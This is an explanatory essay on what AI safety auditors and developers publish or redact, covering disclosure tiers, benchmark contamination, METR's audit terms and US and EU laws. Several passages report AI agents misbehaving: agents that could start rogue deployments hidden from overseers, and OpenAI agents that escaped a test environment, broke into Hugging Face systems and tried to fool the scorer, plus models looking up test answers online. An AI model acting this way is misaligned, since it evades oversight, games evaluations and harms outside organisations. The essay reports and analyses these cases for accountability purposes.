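A public report should usually leave out working attacks, dangerous answers and most of the test questions that the auditor still uses. Nearly everything else, such as the model tested, the method and the results, helps readers far more than it helps attackers. Details that help both groups are harder to decide on. Auditors keep many test questions secret for a reason that has little to do with attackers.

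Small technical details can change what a result means, and some, such as a test's answer format, are of no use to an attacker. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as its older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which a model has to pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. A reader who didn't know that the first version was easier could conclude that the newer model was no more dangerous than the old one.

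### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a report by who should receive them. It aims to avoid information hazards and "attention hazards", which arise when a report makes people aware of a possible misuse.

| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, testers' expertise, main results and limitations; one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed |
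| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full accounts of who might attack and how; detailed methods and interpretation; how the testers enhanced the model |
| Only those who need it to act, such as the developer, the auditor and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, specialised training data and private question sets |

Some items' tiers can depend on the result. A report would normally name the model, for example, but the Forum would withhold the name if the model had a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. It also recommends naming models that are already publicly available, so that outside experts can help. The two recommendations conflict when a model already on sale has such a weakness. One solution is to withhold the name until the developer has had time to fix the weakness, then publish it,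 because customers need to know which product failed.

The Forum would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. A fix is a good reason to share more, but the passing of a year is a much weaker one, because an attack on a model with public weights may still work.

Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. The public relies on that claim, and there should be fewer dangerous details to withhold. If the model does have the ability, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Reports could therefore become less informative as models become more dangerous and outsiders have more reason to check them.

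The tiers reflect the preliminary views of the Forum's member companies, and they mix security secrets with trade secrets. The Forum wants to keep specialised training data private both because someone could misuse it and because it is proprietary. Anyone who withholds something from a report should state which reason applies, because only the risk of misuse concerns public safety.

### What STREAM asks developers to publish

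McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, start from what an outside expert needs in order to judge a test. Their standard covers question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat:** what ability the test measures, who might misuse it, and what score would be worrying.
- **Test design:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, and how graders marked them.
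- **Effort to bring out the model's abilities:** the version tested, its safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing time that testers used.
- **Results:** average or best scores, margins of uncertainty, and the effect of changing the test conditions.
- **Comparison:** how human experts did, or another way to interpret the score.
- **Conclusions:** what evidence would have changed them, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

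A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting the whole of it.

STREAM requires a developer to publish at least one example question and answer, but allows the developer to black out large parts of them to hide hazardous details. In a made-up example by McCaslin and colleagues, labels replace the name of a pathogen and about 1,000 words of laboratory procedure. A reader can still see that the question requires a complete plan rather than a single fact, and that it is about average in difficulty for the test.

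The developer can also leave out a sensitive detail without losing points, as long as it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about it in the report. The public then has to trust the independent body, but no longer has to rely on the developer's word alone.

The two schemes differ most over how much to disclose about testers' efforts to bring out a model's abilities. The Forum puts most of this information in its second tier, though it notes that many experts wanted it public. STREAM asks for it in detail, with a statement from an independent body where secrecy is necessary. STREAM's approach seems better, because a low score means little if the testers hardly tried. Even the Forum suggests that a report could state how many hours testers spent, which would reveal none of their methods.

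STREAM grades only how well a developer reports a test. A developer could therefore get full marks for fully describing a poor test, although the description should let an expert see what was wrong with the test.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on three models released in spring 2025, before the standard existed: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria in their comparison, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met any of the other seven. None of the reports included an example question. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons knowledge, so a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something.

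Fear of helping an attacker can't explain all the gaps, though it might explain the missing examples. Google's report didn't compare Gemini with human experts on its chemical and biological tests, even though other researchers had published experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues made the comparison, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

### Openness as the default

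The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that auditors should publish as much as they safely can. In its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the institute asks every auditor to state a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It argues that nobody can trust, compare or base decisions on the results without this information.

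One of its examples shows how much readers can learn from a score's margin of error, which is harmless to publish. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74 to 89 percent on similar questions. If another model gets 87, the difference could easily be chance, but a report that gives only the two scores would make the second model look better.

The institute would withhold three kinds of material: dangerous datasets, attack methods, and test questions that developers could train on. Like the Forum, it also distinguishes three audiences. The public would get an account of how experts built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with made-up examples, but not the dataset itself. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, follows a similar policy. Its public release includes the marking scheme, the analysis code,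 overall results, and descriptions of 24 scenarios with placeholders for the sensitive details.

The institute's rule for attack methods is harder to apply. Under this rule, auditors should leave out of public reports every feature of a test that could help malicious actors, but almost any fact could help them slightly, including the fact that an attack worked. Auditors would do better to consider whether a detail saves an attacker substantial work, and whether readers could judge the finding without it.

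The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. In February 2026 the network listed what to share and what to withhold among its open questions, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, mainly covers what auditors should record: every change to the test, the model version and settings, whether safeguards were on, and full logs of questions and answers. It leaves open what to publish, and it does not cover attempts to break safeguards, which produce many of the most dangerous findings. But good records make selective publication safer, because an auditor can later show the full logs to someone entitled to check the report.

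### Why a published test wears out

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives two reasons for not releasing the exact prompts in a test of safeguards. Releasing them makes misuse easier and makes it harder to establish that nobody has trained a model on them. The second problem, known as contamination, affects even harmless questions, because a published test can end up in training data, as can questions sent to a developer's servers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers this likely even when developers act in good faith.

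*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of leaked test questions in models with public weights. The researchers gave each of four models a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text and reference answer matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

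Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake. Its average over 20 tests was 85.17, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores are probably too harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a different check, in which some popular models' accuracy fell by up to 13 percent on an unpublished version of GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

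A model can also find published answers during the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, caught models using the internet to look up solutions to hacking exercises.

Contamination and information hazards call for different precautions. The developer has to see a dangerous prompt, but shouldn't see questions the auditor will reuse. Removing the name of a virus makes a question less dangerous, but a model trained on the redacted question can still learn from it. Contamination no longer matters once an auditor stops using a question, whereas instructions for a weapon remain dangerous.

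Auditors can therefore publish harmless questions when they retire them, so that other researchers can look for mistakes and recheck old scores. Until then, they can publish samples. *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation test, publishes models' scores and a few sample questions that aren't in the live test. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, is building a programme that keeps test data on the agency's own systems but publishes each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty. Other tests, such as LiveBench, regularly add new questions, although *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date doesn't prove a question is new to a model.

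Publishing part of a test can also expose contamination. Suppose an auditor divides 400 questions at random, publishes 100 and keeps 300 private. A year later, a new model gets 90 percent of the public questions right and 70 percent of the private ones. The 20-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about 8 points, so the model or its developer probably used the published questions. The auditor can still rely on the private score. The Canadian institute thinks auditors have to withhold a large part of a test, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

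Both concerns apply to a test about weapons. The auditor can publish a redacted sample, but should keep the dangerous questions secret even after retiring them.

### One finding, written three ways

In the invented chatbot audit, the auditor had 200 questions about chemical weapons and found three phrasings that got past the safeguards. The developer needs its report first:

> Three phrasings defeat the safeguards of version 4.1. The annex gives their exact wording, the settings, and how often each phrasing worked in 20 tries. It also contains 15 of the 46 questions on which the chatbot gave useful help. The auditor is keeping the other 185 questions for a retest.

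As with the jailbreak reported to four developers, the auditor leaves out the harmful answers and keeps some material back to test the repair.

The regulator has to decide whether to act, and whether other companies have the same problem:

> The chatbot gave useful help on 46 of 200 questions, and 34 of those concern one stage of production, which is named in the annex. One phrasing also works on two other companies' chatbots. The developer disputed the finding for two weeks before starting to fix the problem. One of the six chemists who marked the answers considers 9 of the 46 answers no more useful than a textbook. Regulators may read all the questions and answers at the auditor's office.

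The public version comes out after the repair:

> The auditor tested whether version 4.1 would give an untrained person useful help with a chemical weapon. Six chemists wrote 200 questions and marked the answers. A typical question is why a step in making [name removed] has failed. The chatbot gave useful help on 2 questions when the auditor asked them plainly, and on 46, or 23 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 17 to 29), when the auditor reworded them in ways that take no technical skill. The developer changed its safeguards on 3 June. The number of useful answers then fell from 31 to 3 on the 185 questions that the auditor had not given to the developer. This report omits the phrasings, the answers and the other questions because they could help someone make a weapon. A government institute has read them and confirms these figures. The developer paid for the audit.

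A member of the public can check whether version 4.1 is the one they use, whether the margin of error fits the number of questions, and whether the auditor had a financial interest. They can see that the repair helped but didn't solve the whole problem. They can't repeat the original test, because they don't have the phrasings or the unrepaired chatbot, and they can't tell whether other phrasings still work. The developer might also have found the 185 questions in its server logs and blocked them individually. A test in a secure enclave could have prevented this.

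The public version also leaves out two facts that would not help an attacker: the developer's two-week dispute and the chemist's doubt about 9 of the answers. STREAM asks developers to report disagreements of the second kind. Without those 9 answers, the result would be 37 out of 200, or 18.5 percent. Readers of the public version cannot tell that either fact is missing.

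## Who decides what is removed from a report, and can anyone check?

The developer usually decides which of its private information stays out of a report, and the auditor decides about everything else. Readers can't check the removals themselves. At best, someone who has seen the full text can tell them whether the missing parts matter. METR published under two different sets of terms in 2026 and has been unusually open about how those terms affected what it wrote.

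### Two sets of terms

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved what private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

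The other report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It came out in August, after two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices looking into the attack on Hugging Face.

| | Four developers, May 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing information | Each company could remove or anonymise its own private information | OpenAI could remove any private information except the high-level scope and terms |
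| Stopping the report | No company could veto it, but each could leave silently before approving the use of its information | METR mentions no separate veto |
| Commenting on a draft | METR sent a draft a week ahead, as a notice and not for approval, and made minor edits | OpenAI gave feedback, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone |
| Setting the scope | METR designed the exercise | The investigation covered seven agreed questions, and OpenAI set the dates |

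OpenAI had more power over the August report than any company had over the one in May. In May, METR could also use published documents, its own tests of public models, and information from the other companies, so no single company could have removed all the evidence. In August, nearly all the evidence was OpenAI's private information, so its right to remove such information, if used fully, would have been close to a veto. OpenAI instead let METR publish findings that contradicted OpenAI's first account of the attack, and it invited the researchers back with more data after they noted that their set of transcripts was incomplete. But the same terms would have allowed a much less cooperative company to block those findings and withhold the extra data.

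The silent exit in the May terms could distort a report even if nothing is removed from it. Suppose six companies join a similar exercise, and the auditor finds 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 6 serious problems, an average of 3. If the two worst companies leave silently, the average falls to 1.5, and readers don't know that anyone left. The auditor could prevent silent exits by publishing a list of participants at the start. But some companies might then refuse to join, and METR says it offered the silent exit because it needed good working relationships.

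### What the summary statement can assure

Both reports begin with a redaction summary statement, in which the auditor says whether a company removed anything important to the auditor's conclusions. In August METR wrote that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each removal. If they had failed to agree on an important one, METR would have had to qualify the statement, as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion on a company's accounts.

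The statement is useful because the people making it have seen the missing text. If they are candid, readers know that the removals didn't turn a bad result into a good one. But the statement covers only what matters to the auditor's conclusions. For instance, a reader of the May report might want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, but METR deliberately avoided inviting such comparisons. The statement also can't cover evidence that a company never showed the auditor, or questions outside the agreed scope.

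METR acknowledges that its May exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It judged subjectively which removals were important enough to mention. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, but METR didn't think any of these removals called for a qualified statement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting removals, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In August METR also knew that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in after a serious incident, and this affected its decisions about drafting and removals. It stands by its conclusions in both reports.

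A reader who commented on the May report thought these admissions might be its most important part, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right, since an evaluator can't get access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Money has little to do with it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, though it used about $400,000 of free credits, and METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

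Suppose developers remove something important from 20 of every 100 reports, and the auditor admits it in only half of those cases. The auditor then states in the other 90 reports that nothing important was removed, and 10 of those statements, or one in nine, are misleading. Without any statement, one report in five would be missing something important. So even an imperfect statement gives readers some information, but how much depends on how willing the auditor is to annoy the developer.

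In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Removals for "IP"

In the August report, METR gives intellectual property as the reason OpenAI removed some figures about the amount of data, part of a name that one agent had given itself, and most of the direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of that reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

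These were all trade-secret removals, and METR doesn't mention security as a reason for any of them. A model's raw reasoning has commercial value because competitors can train their own models on it. But the copying campaigns described earlier involved millions of exchanges, and another 70 or so short passages would hardly help anyone copy a model. A particular passage might still reveal a valuable technique, which would be a good reason to remove it but wouldn't explain a limit on the total number.

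The limit makes the report harder to check. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and much of the evidence for their motives is in what they wrote. A paraphrase includes METR's interpretation, and a reader who doubts it can't check it against the original words.

Auditors can also describe removals by the type of material. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who works there, listed what METR had removed from the report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about that, but they can see that the list doesn't include any test scores.

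### Disagreeing with the developer

Sometimes the developer writes the report, and the auditor reviews it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what was being withheld from the public. METR also received the unredacted version of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and its review (METR, 2026) discusses both the redactions and the report's argument.

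An auditor who has seen private material can still criticise the developer in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, with access to some private evidence, and found that it didn't adequately support the conclusion.

Much of the disagreement was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that AI might add to the danger by speeding up research considerably before it could automate research completely.

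METR said that if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The public thus learned that Anthropic had supported a probably correct conclusion with a weak argument. It is less clear whether METR would be as blunt if it thought a model on sale was dangerous.

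METR's second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), took into account the planned changes that Anthropic had shown METR. It notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report under review relied heavily on private evidence that it only summarised, such as the survey and Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster research. METR didn't review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. A reviewer who checked only for blacked-out passages would have found nothing wrong, even though readers couldn't see most of the evidence.

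### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, in a statement dated 22 September, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that in the same statement OpenAI recognised a need to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

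Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position.

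Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their findings and what they published, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms until those firms were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said that it normally removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

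OpenAI's reply fits the August investigation quite well but is less consistent with the contract excerpts the company published earlier, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. If OpenAI no longer requires that approval, it could publish the new terms.

Anthropic has a point about new firms, which are more likely to misunderstand a test or reveal a secret by accident. But it could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft and protect secrets by asking the auditor to remove particular passages. A right to approve the whole report also lets Anthropic block an accurate finding. New firms are probably the least able to object, because they have no reputation to lose by continuing to work for Anthropic and no other developers waiting to hire them.

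Some evaluators also depend on Anthropic for money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures address the fear of leaks more directly than control over a report does. But staff may speak less openly to an auditor if a colleague is watching, and a ban on working at two companies would be a heavy burden if it applied to a whole organisation and not just to individuals. Auditors can also take their own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and METR limits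 information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved.

Reuters reports that the companies are worried about rivals rather than attackers. One of its sources also said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power a company uses for training may interest competitors, but it also helps an auditor judge how quickly the next model could become dangerous. Removing it for commercial reasons harms the public in a way that removing a working jailbreak doesn't.

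### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors get much of their information from the developer's staff, and the terms of an engagement can't protect information that never reaches the auditor. Around the time of these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October and reported that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

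The two sides disagree about why the researchers were fired. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

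The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

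Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. If the researchers gave METR something that OpenAI had a good reason to keep private, dismissing them may have been justified, even if they meant well. If OpenAI objected to frank but harmless answers, it punished them for giving the kind of answers an audit depends on. "Sensitive information" could mean a security secret, a trade secret or an embarrassing fact, and OpenAI could have said which of these it was without revealing the information.

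Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an auditor. The researchers said in their letter that they feared communications about their firing had discouraged open disagreement over safety. An auditor can't mention this effect in a redaction summary statement, because it doesn't know what employees withheld. Developers could reduce the problem by giving staff written rules about what they may share with a named auditor, and someone to ask when unsure.

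### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to settle some of these questions in advance with AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluation. SecureBio, a forum member that tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published its own practices under five of its conditions.

| Condition in AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Asks for a version close to the one customers will use and another without safeguards, and says publicly if its access was inadequate |
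| Few conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks developers to cover its costs, discloses this, and never accepts payment that depends on the results |
| Autonomy in the analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and writing of its public reports |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the results, the settings, the versions it tested and how long it had |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds information hazards and protected intellectual property, and says whether this materially affects its conclusions |

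SecureBio shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can point out confidential business information. Developers have no authority to remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. Information hazards are a separate reason for removal. To identify them, SecureBio uses an existing set of questions that models should refuse, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments, so the developer isn't the only one to judge what is dangerous.

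These terms are stricter than OpenAI's in August, which let it remove any private information for any reason. But a developer might sincerely consider a figure a trade secret when it is also the unfavourable finding. The rule against hiding bad results depends on the developer's purpose, which an auditor can rarely prove, and SecureBio doesn't name anyone to settle such a dispute. A better rule would forbid removing any result needed to understand a conclusion, whatever the developer's motive.

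Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond the standard. It normally publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to keep people from taking its findings out of context, and it corrects its reports if it finds an error or changes its mind. It also gives developers overall scores but not the solutions to its private tests, since they could use detailed results to prepare a model for particular questions.

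### How someone could check

In the invented chatbot audit, the developer might ask the auditor to remove four things from the public report. The table shows what three possible remedies would do about each one.

| What the developer wants removed | Its stated reason | Named categories | Neutral reviewer | Regulator's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three phrasings that defeat the safeguards | Security | Tell readers that the report omits an attack | Confirms the reason | Lets the regulator check that the repair works |
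| The training method that weakened the safeguards | Trade secret | Tell readers that part of the explanation is missing | Judges whether readers need a summary | Lets the regulator ask other companies whether they use the method |
| The developer's two-week dispute of the finding | Trade secret | Show a label but can't expose it as wrong | Rejects the reason | Lets the regulator see the delay |
| A test that the developer never showed the auditor | None | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the regulator can demand records |

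With **named categories**, the auditor would mark each gap in the text, say roughly how much is missing, and label it as a security secret, a trade secret or personal data. This takes almost no work and gives an attacker very little information. Embarrassment would not be an allowed category, so a developer that wanted to hide the dispute would have to give a false reason. But labels can be very broad. "IP" covered both the figures and the quotations in the August report, and readers still can't judge whether either removal was necessary. Each label should therefore come with a short description, as in Sato's list.

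A neutral reviewer could compare the full report with the public one and say publicly which removals were unjustified, without revealing what was removed. METR did something like this for Anthropic's sabotage reports, but it depends on Anthropic for future access, so it isn't fully neutral. Someone other than the developer would have to choose and pay the reviewer.

More people would then see the secrets, but not everyone has to see all of them. A reviewer could judge the removal of the two-week dispute without reading the three phrasings, and a government chemist could check those separately. But the full text isn't enough if the developer left out important evidence, as METR's review of the automated research report illustrates. The reviewer should also be able to ask for the evidence behind a summary.

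A regulator could hold a copy of each full report. Unlike an auditor, it doesn't need the developer's goodwill, and it may be able to act on what it reads. If auditors had to notify the regulator at the start of each engagement, no company could quit an audit without the regulator knowing. The regulator would have to protect its copies, because a collection of full audit reports would be very valuable to an attacker. For the most dangerous passages, the regulator could read them at the auditor's office instead of storing them. It would also need enough expert staff to use the reports. In the Belfer Center study, policymakers took up few of the adverse findings, even though all of them were public.

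None of the three would reveal that an auditor had softened a claim before anyone else saw it. An auditor could reduce this problem by keeping its first complete draft and giving it to the neutral reviewer with the final version. For the August investigation, METR's private reports to OpenAI could have served this purpose. The reviewer could then have seen which changes came from OpenAI's removals and which came from METR's efforts to stay on good terms with the company.

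## What do laws require to be published, and what may be withheld?

The main European and American laws on advanced AI require developers to publish summaries or edited versions of their safety documents. All of them let developers remove material to protect commercial secrets as well as security and public safety. The laws differ more in who can read the full text and who is told why something was removed.

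### Europe

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The Act applies to the systems that choose which posts and videos people see, though it isn't mainly about AI. Auditors get access to all relevant data and premises. They can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and their fee can't depend on the result.

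The company has to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Article 42(5) lets it remove anything that might disclose confidential information about itself or its users, create significant vulnerabilities in its service, undermine public security or harm users. If it removes anything, it has to send the complete report and its reasons to the European Commission and a national regulator, but the article doesn't give the public a right to see those reasons.

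"Confidential information" is a broad term. The developer in the invented chatbot audit could try to use the term to hide the two weeks it spent disputing the finding, although the regulators would see that it had done so.

The EU AI Act requires developers to publish less. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give their test results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, when it asks. Article 78 obliges officials, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The protection for trade secrets has exceptions, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

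The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more detailed than the Act. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply. Signatories normally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that evaluators should get adequate access, information and time.

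Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model and may remove only what national security law requires them to remove. They publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The code also protects outside evaluators who get free access to a model after its release. A developer may not train on their questions without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, as long as they follow certain rules. One rule is to respect the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 working days except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. These protections are much better for an auditor than a contract that requires the company's written approval to publish, although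 they don't cover every evaluation before release.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with revenues above $500 million a year. The act doesn't require an audit, but these developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

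Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer may remove passages from its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years. This resembles the system of named categories discussed earlier. But the developer doesn't have to send the original to anyone, so a false description could easily go unnoticed.

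SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Outside auditors aren't on that list, so an employee who reveals such a problem when answering METR's questions may have no protection under this part of the Act, even if the same disclosure to the attorney general would be protected.

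New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the California law, including its grounds for redaction. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter in one respect, because it would have let state officials ask to read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

Akerman, a law firm, points out that neither state yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. The published documents show what a developer promised to do, but readers can't tell from them whether it did.

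### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
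- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

OpenAI's agents took private files from Hugging Face, but nobody has reported any injuries or damage on anything like that scale, which rules out the first three definitions. The fourth is closer, because the agents got out of their test environment and were trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. But a scorer is there to measure success on a test, not to control agents. The agents also broke into computers mainly by exploiting technical flaws, not by deceiving OpenAI. A regulator applying the fourth definition would have to prove both deception against OpenAI's controls and a materially higher catastrophic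 risk.

The exception for tests probably doesn't explain the result, because ExploitGym wasn't designed to bring out deception.

A high reporting threshold spares officials from sorting through thousands of minor faults, but it also gives the state no right to hear about a serious near miss, which might be the best warning it gets. A better definition would include any break-in by a model to an outside organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. The breaches found so far in 2026 would have produced a manageable number of reports.

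The EU code uses a lower threshold. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the Hugging Face attack fits that description much better. The report would go to the AI Office, so the public might not see it.

### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

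Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act.

The developer can require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for a description of a working attack. But an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to defend a critical finding months later, so the developer should have to justify such a restriction for each kind of document.

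The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reports, not whether its models are safe. Akerman compares the approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. If a developer promises in its framework to ask a model 200 questions about chemical weapons before release, the auditor checks whether it did. A developer that promises only 20 questions can still get a clean report.

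The auditor's report has to describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations and the reasons for them;
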